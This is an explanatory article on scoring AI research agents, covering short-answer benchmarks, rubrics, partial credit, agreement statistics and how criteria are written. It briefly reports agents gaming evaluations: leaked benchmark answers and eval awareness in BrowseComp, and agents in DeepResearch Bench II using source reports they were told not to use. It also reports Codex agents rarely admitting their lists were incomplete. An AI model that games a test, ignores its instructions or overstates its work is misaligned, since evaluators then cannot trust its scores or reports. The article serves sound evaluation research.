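# Scoring AI agents on open-ended web research: rubrics, partial credit and agreement with experts

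## What is a research rubric, and why not mark answers simply right or wrong?

A research rubric is a list of requirements that a grader uses to score the answer to a research question. Evaluators use rubrics for language models that search the web and write up what they find, because these models' answers are rarely wholly right or wrong. With a rubric, the grader can give partial credit to an answer that gives the correct figure without a source, or names nine of the twelve companies the user wanted.

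The systems under test are agents, which are language models that work in a loop, choosing each step based on what the last one returned. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop to three actions: a search, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets; a fetch, which returns the text of one page; and a stop, after which the agent gives its answer. The trace is the record of everything the agent did before answering. The final answer is the part the user reads, and it can be anything from a single number to a report of several thousand words.

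Suppose a user asks how many people pay for ChatGPT. An agent will probably find a number in its first search or two, but it will be hard to tell whether that number is the right one. Some published figures will be a year old. Some count only individual subscribers, while others add the seats that companies buy for their staff. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) describe this as a main hazard of looking up numbers in *Deep Research Bench*, a set of 89 web research tasks from the startup FutureSearch, because many wrong figures look credible and differ only in having a slightly different definition or an old date. If no usable figure exists, the agent has to estimate one, perhaps by dividing subscription revenue by an average price, and must then find those inputs too. An agent that gets each input right 90% of the time will get four inputs all right only about 66% of the time. Yet an estimate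 with three sound inputs and one bad one is much more useful than a guess.

Such questions also take people a long time. For *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) from Ohio State University and Amazon, seven people attempted 30 of the 130 web research tasks, with three people on each task. The average task took 18 minutes and 110 web pages spread over 8 websites. The longest took 44 minutes, and the one that required the most pages took 375. These figures are underestimates, because participants could stop after an hour, or sooner if they saw no way forward, and some skipped steps or made mistakes. Only 54% of their attempts met every requirement; one participant, for example, listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as an American institution.

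Building a list can take far longer. Some of FutureSearch's tasks require finding every item that fits a description, such as all incidents in which a pathogen leaked from a laboratory. Bosse and colleagues say that some of these take a person "hours to days", and that people often finish unsure whether they missed something.

### Questions with one short answer

Evaluators can avoid much of this trouble by asking only questions that have a single short answer. The best-known benchmark of this kind is OpenAI's BrowseComp, which *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes as a set of 1,266 questions on subjects from entertainment to geography. People wrote the questions so that the answers would be hard to find but easy to check. They also confirmed that existing models, including an early version of OpenAI's research agent, could not answer them.

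Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a question in *Bathys*, though they built theirs to train agents. The agent must find the release year of a film featuring three actors, each identified only by another role: Ivan Locke in *Locke*, Winston Churchill in *Darkest Hour* and Charlie Croker in the 1969 film *The Italian Job*. It has to work out that these are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine, then compare their filmographies. Any two of them share several films from different years, but all three appear together only in *The Dark Knight Rises*, so the answer is 2012.

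The writer of such a question starts from the answer. Chen and colleagues choose the target first, then pick three or four clues. Any two of the clues must still fit at least one other candidate with a different answer, but all of them together must rule out every such candidate. They then make the clues vaguer so that each needs its own search. One agent attempts the question repeatedly to test whether it is hard enough, and a second looks for competing answers. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart of BrowseComp, requires the answer to be unique and also to stay the same in future.

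All this effort on the question makes the answer easy to mark. The grader compares "2012" with what the agent wrote. Nobody has to decide how many marks to deduct for a missing source, and the score is simply the percentage of questions answered correctly. The expense is in running the agents, so *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* cut BrowseComp down to a subset of 120 questions that academic laboratories could afford. Exact answers can still be disputed. Chen and colleagues found BrowseComp items whose reference answer has acceptable variants, and one question that may be ambiguous.

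The best agents now score close to the maximum on BrowseComp. *Glasseek* (2026) lists two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, at 65.8% and 67.8%. In June 2026 R&D World (2026) reported 88.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 working as a single agent and 93.3% for a team of agents running the same model. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists GPT-6 Astra at 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4%. The gap between the first and last of these is about 14 of the benchmark's 1,266 questions. Smaller models are not far behind. Chen and colleagues' own agent, built on an open model with 27 billion parameters, reached 80.5%. They had it check its own work and retry when the check failed, and they warn that search tools, retry rules and time budgets can change a score a lot even when the model stays the same.

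High scores on BrowseComp do not necessarily translate to open-ended work. *DRBench Pro* (2026) measures how much of the relevant knowledge an agent covers on professional research tasks. Claude Opus 5 came first with 57%, which leaves room for improvement. That score can't be directly compared with a BrowseComp score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

Short questions leave out most of what people ask. *Mind2Web 2* acknowledges that benchmarks like BrowseComp give valuable signals about some abilities, but argues that requiring one fixed string as the answer systematically pulls them away from the questions real users have. It reports 57 tasks whose answers explicitly depend on the date, such as product prices. The ChatGPT question would fail both of *K-BrowseComp*'s tests, because the number changes from month to month and there is more than one defensible way to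 count it.

A mark of right or wrong also leaves out most of what an evaluator would like to know. Yu and colleagues point out that a correct answer need not come from valid reasoning, and that an incorrect one gives little idea of what failed. One agent might copy the right subscriber figure from a search snippet without opening the page. Another might find a recent revenue figure and the correct prices, then make a mistake in the division. Exact-answer scoring gives the first agent full marks and the second nothing. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), a test that adds images to the search, keeps the short answer but adds sub-goals validated by experts, so that an evaluator can see how far a failed attempt got.

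Answers can also leak onto the web, where an agent can find them during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to BrowseComp questions appear in academic papers, blog posts and discussions on the code-hosting site GitHub. Chen and colleagues blocked a whole website that hosts datasets, along with any page that contained identifying marks of the benchmark, and still could not rule out leakage. Rubrics can leak too, but a single leaked line is enough to earn the full mark when the test checks only for one short string.

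### Criteria, weights and partial credit

A rubric is the full set of criteria for one task, and a criterion is one requirement that the grader judges separately. Each criterion may carry a weight, a number that says how much it counts towards the task score. Partial credit is any score between zero and full marks. If criterion *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and the grader awards it a credit *c*ᵢ between 0 and 1, the simplest rule is a weighted average:

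score = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here is an invented rubric for the ChatGPT question, with two invented answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a number inside the accepted range | 4 | met | half met |
| Cites a page that contains the number or its inputs | 3 | met | not met |
| Says which month the number refers to | 2 | not met | met |
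| Says whether company seats are included | 1 | not met | met |

Answer A earns 4 + 3 of the 10 available points, or 0.70. This is partial credit across criteria, because the grader marks each criterion yes or no and the answer meets only some of them. Answer B gives a number slightly outside the accepted range, and the grader awards it half of the 4 points, which is partial credit within a criterion. Its total is 2 + 2 + 1, or 0.50.

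The designer of the scoring has to decide on the two kinds of credit separately. If the rubric in the table allowed only yes or no, the grader would have to mark answer B's number right or wrong, and B would end with 0.70 or 0.30. To avoid that jump, the designer can allow half marks, but must then define "half" for every criterion. Alternatively, the designer can split the criterion in two, one for a number of the right order of magnitude and one for a number in the narrow range, so that B gets a yes on the first and a no on the second instead of a half mark.

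An all-or-nothing score gives full marks if the answer meets every criterion and zero otherwise, so both invented answers would get zero. *Mind2Web 2* judges each criterion yes or no and reports both this score and a partial score, in which failing certain criteria can remove all credit for a whole part of the answer. Its human participants averaged 0.79 with partial credit and got 54% of attempts completely right. The best agent of mid-2025, OpenAI Deep Research, averaged 0.54 and was completely right on 28% of tasks. The 28% alone doesn't show that the agent had often done a fair part of the job on the other tasks. But the partial score can hide differences that matter to someone who needs a complete answer. Three other systems tied at 0.26, yet one of them, ChatGPT Search, completed 6% of the tasks and another, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, completed 11%.

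*Mind2Web 2* has an average of 34 yes-or-no checks per task. Its developers ran ten systems three times each on 120 tasks, which required roughly 120,000 checks. Many of these involve opening a cited page to see whether it supports a statement. Few projects could pay people to do this many checks, so most are done by a judge model, a language model that reads the answer and a criterion, sometimes with the cited page, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion.

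### Statistics for lists and for graders

When the answer is a list, evaluators usually start with precision, the share of returned items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the agent returned. If 20 US government departments and agencies fit a description, and an agent returns 15 names of which 12 are correct, its precision is 12/15, or 0.80, and its recall is 12/20, or 0.60. An agent can raise precision at the expense of recall by naming only the items it is surest of, or do the reverse by naming every possible candidate.

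F1 combines precision and recall as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the list of 15 it is 0.69, close to the ordinary average of 0.70. F1 falls well below the ordinary average when one of the two figures is much lower than the other. An agent that returned just two names, both correct, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.10. Its F1 would be 0.18, while the ordinary average would be a misleadingly high 0.55.

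*MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) uses F1 to test whether agents can find every relevant item in ten large document collections, covering fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, scored 64.4%. Agents running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, rarely acknowledged that their lists might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the documents. Recall is harder to measure on the open web, where no one may know how many correct items exist. For the laboratory leaks, the evaluator has to rely on the best list available.

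To check whether a judge model can be trusted, an evaluator has an expert grade some of the same answers and compares the verdicts. The raw percentage of matching verdicts is easy to compute but can be misread, because two graders who both pass most criteria will often agree by chance, so measuring agreement needs different statistics.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. Suppose an expert and a judge model each pass 80% of criteria, and their verdicts match on 85%. If the two graded independently of each other, both would pass a criterion 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the time, so chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

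kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.17 / 0.32 ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same 85% agreement would be more impressive if each grader passed only half of the criteria, because chance agreement would then be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. A judge model that passed every criterion without reading anything would match this expert on 80% of them, but its kappa would be 0.

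Kendall's tau measures how closely two scoring methods agree on the ranking of a set of systems. It is the number of pairs of systems that both methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. For example, five agents in *Mind2Web 2* rank in this order by partial credit: OpenAI Deep Research, Grok DeeperSearch, Perplexity Deep Research, Grok DeepSearch, Claude Research. Ranking them by the share of tasks they got completely right swaps only Perplexity Deep Research and Grok DeepSearch. One of the ten pairs changes order, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

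Tau doesn't measure the size of the gaps between systems or agreement on individual verdicts. If a judge model's total for every system were a fifth below the expert's, tau between them would be 1, but their kappa on single criteria could still be poor.

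## How is a long research question broken into steps that can be scored?

An evaluator usually has to answer a research question before breaking it into steps. Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips (2024), in *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents*, did this for eight questions of the kind their startup, FutureSearch, researches for clients in finance and consulting. They worked through each question by hand, noting which routes led to an answer and which pages were misleading. They then outlined an ideal trace and turned it into a list of criteria.

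They ran 18 agents on the questions, pairing five language models with up to four designs each. The designs differed in whether the agent kept an explicit plan and whether it handed subtasks to other agents. The table gives the number of routes with separate criteria and the best score any agent reached, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Question | Routes | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| How many people in China have a disposable income above 100,000 yuan a year? | 4 | 0.94 |
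| What probabilistic forecasts exist for bitcoin passing $90,000 before 2025? | 1 | 0.58 |
| Which Chinese laboratories have trained a model with more than 10²⁴ operations? | 2 | 0.56 |
| Which original sources show how good relations between China and Russia are? | 1 | 0.53 |
| Where does a blog's figure for paying ChatGPT mobile users come from? | 1 | 0.44 |
| How many research scientists work at OpenAI? | 2 | 0.33 |
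| How long after the 2009 flu pandemic began did the first study of antibodies in the population appear? | 2 | 0.21 |
| How many people pay for ChatGPT? | 1 | 0.12 |

Mühlbacher and colleagues call a route a strategy. For the question about Chinese laboratories, one strategy has three criteria: finding a dataset kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, downloading it and computing the answer. Another has two: compiling a list of big models and looking up an estimate of the computing used for each. All four strategies for the income question end with fitting a statistical distribution, but they start from different official figures, such as the average income of each fifth of the population. Whichever strategy the agent chooses, it must also meet three other criteria: avoiding outdated data, avoiding unofficial data and not confusing disposable income with other kinds of income.

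The ChatGPT question asks for the number of paying users in June 2024, excluding the Team tier. The evaluators left that tier out because there are more ways to estimate its size than they could have listed.

The ideal trace starts at OpenAI's pricing page, where the agent learns that the paid tiers are Plus, Team and Enterprise. It then finds a claim that Plus had 3.9 million American subscribers in March 2024 and traces this to a chart in a recorded webcast. (The agents had no tool for viewing charts or video, so they could not have read the figure there.) The agent uses an older figure of 2 million, from July 2023, to estimate growth up to June, and data on mobile subscriptions to help convert American subscribers into a worldwide total. Enterprise had 150,000 users in January 2024 and more than 600,000 in April, so the agent projects that number forward too and adds the two totals.

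### From labels to a score

Mühlbacher and colleagues give each criterion one of four labels: success, partial success, failure or "NA". They use "NA" when the agent never had a chance to meet the criterion because it had failed at something that had to come first. They label the final answer a success, partial success or failure, worth 1, 1/3 or 0, and call this the end-to-end score. The rest is arithmetic:

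strategy score = (successes + 1/3 × partial successes) / number of criteria

final score = 1/2 × best strategy score + 1/2 × end-to-end score

Here are the 14 criteria for the ChatGPT question, with labels for an invented run.

| Criterion | Label |
|---|---|
| Finds the three paid tiers | success |
| Finds the 3.9 million American Plus subscribers | success |
| Traces that figure to its original source | failure |
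| Attempts to account for growth in Plus | success |
| Finds the older figure of 2 million | success |
| Traces the older figure to its original source | partial success |
| Estimates growth in Plus reasonably | partial success |
| Attempts to adjust from American to global numbers | success |
| Finds American and global numbers for mobile subscribers | failure |
| Estimates the ratio between the two reasonably | partial success |
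| Finds the 600,000 Enterprise users | success |
| Attempts to account for growth in Enterprise | failure |
| Finds the older figure of 150,000 Enterprise users | failure |
| Estimates growth in Enterprise reasonably | NA |

The run has six successes and three partial successes, so its strategy score is (6 + 1) / 14 = 0.5. If its final answer is partly successful, the final score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.42.

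A criterion marked "NA" lowers the score as much as a failed one, because it still counts as one of the 14. A developer can use the label to see where the run failed, but the agent still loses credit for every step that depended on the one it missed.

Splitting the score evenly between steps and answer also means that an agent that completes all 14 steps but never combines them into an answer gets 0.5, the same as an agent that completes none of them but gives the right answer. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which happened. In practice, the evaluators could refuse to reward a lucky guess. On the income question, one agent running GPT-4o-mini made up a figure of 10%, which Mühlbacher and colleagues describe as potentially quite accurate, but the model's score for that question was 0.

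No agent scored above 0.12 on the ChatGPT question. A partly successful answer is worth 0.17 even if the agent completes none of the steps, so no agent earned credit for its final answer. The published scores for this question fit a rubric with 15 criteria, one more than the paper lists. Many of the stronger agents found the 3.9 million figure. Three then adjusted it using a claim that 12% of ChatGPT's traffic came from the United States, and most ignored ChatGPT Enterprise. GPT-4o-mini started from 180 million users and assumed that 1% of them paid, based on a Reddit user's guess.

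### What the 2024 scoring rule misses

Half of the score depends on whether the evaluator thought of the agent's strategy. The ChatGPT rubric has no criteria for dividing subscription revenue by price, though this is a sensible way to estimate. Suppose an agent did this, gave a fully successful answer and met only the criterion about tiers. It would score 0.5 × 1/14 + 0.5 = 0.54, while an agent that reached the same answer by the listed steps would score 1. Listing more strategies reduces the problem, as does a catch-all criterion for relevant but unlisted findings, like the one in the China–Russia rubric. But new pages keep appearing on the web, and the best strategy changes with them. The evaluators therefore planned to use their notes to build simulated tasks that would stay fixed.

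Some criteria give an agent credit for searching, whether or not it finds anything. Four of the 11 criteria for the bitcoin question are for attempting to search particular kinds of source, such as options markets and prediction markets. An agent that tried all four and found nothing would score 0.5 × 4/11 = 0.18. The China–Russia rubric has a criterion for noticing that the two countries signed no significant agreements to mark 75 years of diplomatic relations. Such criteria make sense because it is useful in research to know that a good source contains nothing relevant, but they also give some credit to an agent that has nothing to report.

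The formula counts every criterion equally, so a topic's weight depends on how many criteria cover it. Four of the 14 criteria in the ChatGPT rubric, or 29%, concern Enterprise. On the latest figures in the ideal trace, Enterprise accounts for about 13% of the users, and for less once the agent adds Plus subscribers outside the United States. The evaluator can double a step's weight by splitting it into separate criteria for "attempts" and "does it reasonably", as this rubric does with growth. Each step also counts for more in a shorter strategy. On the laboratories question, compiling a list of big models counts for half of a strategy score, while finding Epoch AI's page counts for a third.

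Each agent attempted each question only once. Mühlbacher and colleagues warn that results may vary a fair amount from run to run, and advise averaging over several questions. Even the averages are close, with OpenAI's o1-preview at 0.41 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.39 if we take each model's best design on every question. Changing one of Claude's eight answers from failure to partial success would close that gap. Averaging over all the designs reverses the order, with Claude at 0.26 and o1-preview at 0.23, because o1-preview occasionally did very well but Claude did fairly well more often. These models are long out of date, and FutureSearch built the larger Deep Research Bench in 2025.

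### Credit for the trace or credit for the answer

The ideal-trace criteria apply to what the agent did, which can differ a lot from what it reported. On the laboratories question, one GPT-4o agent had a helper that found Epoch AI's dataset and used it to check whether Alibaba qualified. The main agent saw this but continued with its own incomplete list. Another GPT-4o agent collected a good list of candidates, including DeepSeek, then accidentally deleted it from its memory and continued with more obvious names.

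Giving these agents credit would show a developer that they came close, which calls for a different fix than never finding anything. It also helps scores rise gradually as models improve, which Mühlbacher and colleagues wanted so that they could extrapolate. But a client who asked for the list doesn't benefit from a dataset the agent found and ignored. Scoring traces also requires access to them, which companies that run closed research systems don't always give.

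*MiroEval* (2026), from the AI company MiroMind, uses a judge model to extract the key findings from a system's trace and from its report, then measures how much of each is reflected in the other. On 70 text-only tasks, 13 research systems scored between 60 and 87 out of 100 for including the trace's findings in the report, but only 37 to 63 for supporting the report's conclusions with findings in the trace. The unsupported material might be invented, or it might come from reasoning that the system did not record. In either case, an evaluator who scored only the trace would miss a lot of what the user reads.

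The same systems tend to do well on both kinds of score. *MiroEval* reports a correlation of 0.88 between its process score and the combined quality and accuracy of the reports. However, half of the process score measures how well the trace and the report match, so the report influences both sides of the comparison. Recalculating the correlation from the published text-only scores gives 0.86 with that half included and 0.78 without it. MiroMind's own models also took first and third place, so it would be useful for a group with no system in the ranking to repeat the comparison.

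*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each step in a trace by how much it contributes to meeting the criteria for the final answer, without listing strategies in advance. Each time the agent visits a page, a judge model compares the page with every criterion and with a record of the support that earlier visits provided. For each criterion, the page earns 0 if it adds nothing, 0.2 for partial new support and 0.5 for valuable new evidence. The sum over all criteria can't exceed 1. The judge then adds the new support to the record.

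Suppose the agent is researching the number of ChatGPT subscribers and opens an article that gives a credible total and some indication of the date. The article might earn 0.5 for the total and 0.2 for the date. A second article with the same facts would earn nothing. A third, explaining that the total excludes company seats, might earn 0.5 for the criterion about seats. A search that returned all three links gets the sum of their credits, capped at 1. Searches also earn 0.1 each time a snippet from an unopened page supports a criterion.

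This avoids the main weakness of the ideal trace, because any route that finds relevant evidence earns credit, but it still can't show that the agent used the evidence. Zhu and colleagues train agents using these credits combined with a reward for the final report. Training on the final report alone gives every step in an attempt the same reward, so a useless search gets reinforced if the report is good. Adding credit for steps raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks from 58.2 to 61.7 out of 100.

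Both kinds of credit contributed to the result. Zhu and colleagues tested removing parts of the method on three benchmarks. The average score fell by 3.5 points without credit for steps, by 2.3 points when the research steps no longer received the reward for the final report, and by 3.0 points without the record of earlier support. Without that record, an agent can earn credit repeatedly by opening pages with the same information.

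### Conclusions that depend on one another

An evaluator without access to an agent's traces can still look for intermediate steps in its answer. *Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has 102 questions with short answers, each with a checklist of the conclusions needed to reach the answer. Each checklist has about 12 conclusions, and most depend on earlier ones, with an average dependency depth of 10.4.

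One question starts from a photograph of a phone. The agent must recognise an iPhone 15 Pro Max, connect its titanium frame to two American spy planes, and work out which plane retired later. That plane's flight simulator leads to a museum in Dallas, which leads to the Smithsonian Institution. Eventually the agent has to read the first word on an interviewee's shirt in a government video. If it mistakes the phone for a Samsung, the later steps no longer follow.

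Guo and colleagues report four scores. Overall accuracy is the share of questions with a correct final answer. Strict accuracy also requires the response to state every conclusion on the checklist. The checklist score is the average share of conclusions stated correctly, and the dependency-aware checklist score gives credit for a conclusion only if the response also states everything it depends on. If *a* is 1 when the response states a conclusion correctly and 0 otherwise, the rule for that last score is:

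credit for a conclusion = *a* × the product of the credits of its direct prerequisites

In a straight chain of 12 conclusions, a response that omits only the third gets 11/12, or 0.92, on the ordinary checklist. Its dependency-aware score is 2/12, or 0.17, because everything after the gap loses its credit. If the chain branches, conclusions on a branch that doesn't need the missing one keep theirs. This is harsher than FutureSearch's "NA", which applies when the agent never got a chance at a later step. Here the response may state the later step correctly and still get nothing for it. (Rules under which one failure removes credit elsewhere are a form of gating.)

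The two checklist scores were close. GPT-5.5, the model with the best overall accuracy, scored 73.6% on the ordinary checklist and 70.3% on the dependency-aware one. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest drop, from 46.7% to 37.8%.

Credit for steps and credit for answers agreed much less. OpenAI's o3 answered 34.3% of the questions correctly and had a dependency-aware step score of 34.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only about half as many correctly (17.6%) but scored 61.5% for its steps. If we averaged steps and answers equally, as FutureSearch did, Claude would score higher than o3, at about 40% to 34%.

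This may be partly because some models write out more of their intermediate conclusions than others. A response that gives the right answer but leaves out the working loses credit for steps the agent may well have taken. For example, o4-mini answered 35.3% of questions correctly, but its strict accuracy was 20.6%.

A high step score doesn't prove that the agent did any research. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no search tool in this test and still got a dependency-aware score of 70.1%, almost the same as GPT-5.5 with web search. Guo and colleagues say their scores cannot establish whether a conclusion came from retrieval. A model can also state it from memory or from what it recognises in the image.

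### Subtasks ranked by what the user needs

*DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the request itself into subtasks. Its 150 tasks come from trending topics on social media and have 3,546 criteria in total. One task asks the agent to list the Chinese universities in a global top 100 and analyse their strengths and weaknesses. If the agent lists the wrong universities, the analysis is useless to the person who asked.

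For each subtask, a judge model first decides whether the response did what the subtask asked, and gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for instruction following. It then checks the factual claims by searching the web, which gives a factuality score between 0 and 1, and marks the reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1. The three marks combine as follows:

subtask score = 1/2 × instruction following × (factuality + reasoning)

The criteria are cascading, which means accurate facts and good reasoning count only to the extent that the response did what was asked. If an agent lists half of the universities, has 80% of its facts right and earns full marks for reasoning, its subtask score is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 + 1) = 0.45. If it skips the subtask, the score is 0.

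Han and colleagues also report a separate factuality score, which leaves skipped subtasks out of the average. An agent that attempted only the easy subtasks could therefore get a high factuality score, though its instruction-following score would suffer. FutureSearch would have kept the skipped subtasks in the denominator.

To combine the subtasks, the people who wrote each task imagined a response that left just one subtask unsatisfied. They judged whether it would be unhelpful, deficient or still acceptable, and this sets the importance of the subtask. They also grouped minor subtasks that a response can miss individually, but not all together. A fixed set of rules then turns the subtask scores into a grade from 1 to 4:

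- The grade is 4 only if every subtask has a perfect score.
- It is 1 if the essential subtasks average 0, if the important ones average below 0.3, or if both averages are below 0.5. Each group of minor subtasks enters the average for important ones as a single item.
- It is 3 if the essential subtasks average at least 0.5 and the important ones at least 0.7, with no important subtask at zero and at least one of the grouped minor subtasks above zero.
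- Otherwise it is 2.

Suppose the list of universities is essential and scores 0.9, the strengths and weaknesses are important and score 0.8 and 0.7 respectively, and a group of minor subtasks averages 0.7. The response gets a 3. If it left out the weaknesses, it would get a 2, and if it left out the list, it would get a 1 no matter how good the rest was.

No system reached an average grade of 3. The best, GPT-5.4 with search tools, averaged 2.89 and passed every criterion on 48% of subtasks. Systems can rank differently by average grade than by the number of subtasks passed. Grok 3 Deep Research passed 30% of subtasks and averaged 2.48, while Claude Opus 4.6 with search passed 26% and averaged 2.79. A system can earn a higher grade by satisfying the subtasks that matter most.

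Han and colleagues compared these grades with users' ratings on a sample covering 300 subtasks. They report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (the weighted version treats a disagreement between 1 and 4 as worse than one between 2 and 3). But the users saw the subtask results as well as the reports before rating, so the agreement is probably higher than if they had judged the reports alone.

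## Who writes the criteria, and what are they based on?

With only eight questions, FutureSearch's evaluators could answer them all by hand before writing any criteria. A benchmark with a hundred report-length tasks needs thousands of criteria, and its developers must decide who will write them and what the writers will work from. These choices determine much of the benchmark's cost and affect which good answers lose marks.

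### People writing from scratch

People wrote every criterion in *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark mainly from the data company Scale AI. It has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 for each prompt. Three people worked on each prompt. The first drafted the prompt and its criteria, often starting from questions on user forums. The second gave feedback until the two agreed, and the third independently reviewed the result and made the final changes. The project took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 per prompt.

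Sharma and colleagues call all of these people experts, but define an expert as someone with a strong STEM background who is skilled at designing and evaluating tasks. The writers chose subjects they were familiar with, but didn't have to be specialists in them. This probably matters little for a prompt about finding an apartment, but may matter more for historical analysis, one of the benchmark's largest categories.

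The criteria fall into six kinds, shown here with shortened versions of the paper's examples.

| Kind of criterion | Example of a prompt | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit requirements | Compare X and Y and recommend one | Compare them on relevant traits and make a clear recommendation |
| Implicit requirements | Explain a medical treatment | Mention side effects or costs, though the user didn't ask |
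| Synthesis of information | Summarise several studies on renewable energy | Identify trends that run across the studies |
| Use of references | Summarise recent findings on language models | Cite key papers and link claims to them |
| Communication quality | Write a short blog post for a general audience | Be concise, well organised and light on jargon |
| Instruction following | Summarise this without mentioning topic Z | Leave out topic Z |

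Implicit requirements depend most on the writer's judgement. Someone who asks about a medical treatment probably wants to know its side effects, but may have no interest in its cost. If the writer includes cost, every answer that omits it loses marks. For the three research agents that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2025, implicit requirements and synthesis accounted for 45–50% of failures, partly because the benchmark has so many implicit criteria. Some of these failures will be real oversights, while others will only reflect three people's opinion of what an answer should include.

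Another problem is that a criterion can name a topic without stating the correct facts about it. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a medical benchmark, where one criterion requires the answer to describe common causes of muscle weakness in infants. A judge model that lacks this knowledge will pass an answer that lists the wrong causes. In web research the facts are often recent or obscure, so the judge is even less likely to have the knowledge it needs. Li and colleagues argue that such criteria can test whether an agent planned and organised its report well, but not whether the information is accurate.

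### One expert report per task

Li and colleagues wanted each criterion to contain the answer, and took the answers from published reports. They started with the tasks in an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, and searched for open-access reviews and institutional reports on the same questions. They kept 132 reports that required a lot of searching and substantial analysis, and left out any whose findings depended on physical experiments or on data processing too complex for an agent to reproduce.

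A language model reads each report and proposes a task and a list of yes-or-no criteria. To catch invented criteria, a judge model then scores the report against the list drawn from it. If the report meets fewer than 90% of the criteria for either information or analysis, the first model starts again. People then remove redundant or illogical criteria and clarify the wording. Specialists then look for criteria that are faithful to the report but unnecessary for the task, invented criteria that the judge model missed, and missing points.

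The result is 9,430 criteria, or about 71 per task. The specialists spent over 400 hours on them, which is about three hours per task and two and a half minutes per criterion. This took much less time than writing them from scratch would have, because the reports already drew on weeks or months of research.

In late 2025 the best system, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, met 45% of the criteria. Li and colleagues describe the shortfall as a gap between research systems and human experts, but this comparison favours the experts. Each source report was bound to do well on criteria taken from it, and the 90% check ensured this. Another expert answering the same question would select some different facts and might miss many of the criteria. We would need that expert's score to judge how bad 45% is.

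Criteria that specify the expected conclusion can also penalise a good answer that differs from the report. One of Li and colleagues' examples requires the answer to say that small cities lose labour because of a mismatch in the structure of jobs. An agent that finds strong evidence for another cause gets no credit for it.

The source reports are on the open web, so an agent can find the one it is being compared with. Li and colleagues told the agents not to use these reports, and gave no credit for a criterion when an agent met it by citing one. Some agents used them anyway. Li and colleagues recommend blocking the reports in the search tool, which outsiders can't do when they test a closed commercial system.

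### Requests from real users

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, starts from requests that people made to the company's research agent. The developers sampled 1,000 difficult requests in English from September and October 2025. They counted a request as difficult if the user gave the response a thumbs-down or expressed displeasure afterwards.

Real requests are often private and vague, so a language model rewrote them before any person saw them. It removed personal information and reduced ambiguity, then added context and widened the scope. One request was a string of phrases about the industrial automation market, robot adoption, government initiatives and what they mean for a sales rep, with no country or company named. The final version covers Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, asks for named contracts that Siemens and ABB won there, and lists the sources to prefer.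 A model then removed tasks on which experts would be unlikely to agree about what makes a good answer, and the developers chose 100 of the rest.

Twenty-six specialists, including medical professionals, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the criteria with help from a language model. A first draft usually took 45 to 60 minutes and at least six exchanges with the model. A second specialist reviewed the draft and suggested changes. The developers then scored Perplexity's own agent with the rubric. If it got more than 90%, they sent the task back to the first specialist, because either the task was too easy or the rubric was too lenient. They returned about 45% of tasks this way. Two more experts, one in the subject and one in AI, did the final review and sent back about 10% of the rubrics. The finished benchmark has 3,934 criteria, about half of which check facts.

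The rewriting makes the requests easier to grade but less like the ones people typed. *DRACO* acknowledges that it may over-specify tasks and reduce their natural variety. To handle the sales rep's original request, an agent had to work out which country and companies mattered, or ask. The final version of the task supplies these details, so it can't test whether an agent would do either.

Sending easy tasks back for revision also makes the scores harder to interpret. Perplexity's best system scored 70.5% partly because the developers had revised tasks on which its agent did too well. This is less of a problem for the comparison with other companies, because choosing requests that disappointed Perplexity's users and making the tasks its agent found easy harder should, if anything, have hurt Perplexity. It still came first, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with search, which scored 59.8%.

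### Criteria generated by a model

A language model can write criteria at almost no cost. Sharma and colleagues object that this is circular, because one model defines what a good answer contains, another writes the answer, and a third grades it. If all three miss the same consideration, the score won't reflect the omission.

Defenders of model-drafted criteria usually reply that people review them, but Sharma and colleagues answer that reviewers may anchor on the draft, accepting its general approach and correcting only the details. It's easier to notice a wrong criterion than a missing one. This reasonable worry also applies, to some extent, to the benchmarks with more human involvement. *DRACO*'s specialists drafted their criteria with a model, and a model extracted the first version of *DeepResearch Bench II*'s criteria. To measure the effect, an evaluator would need two rubrics for the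 same tasks, one that people wrote from scratch and one that they edited from a model's draft.

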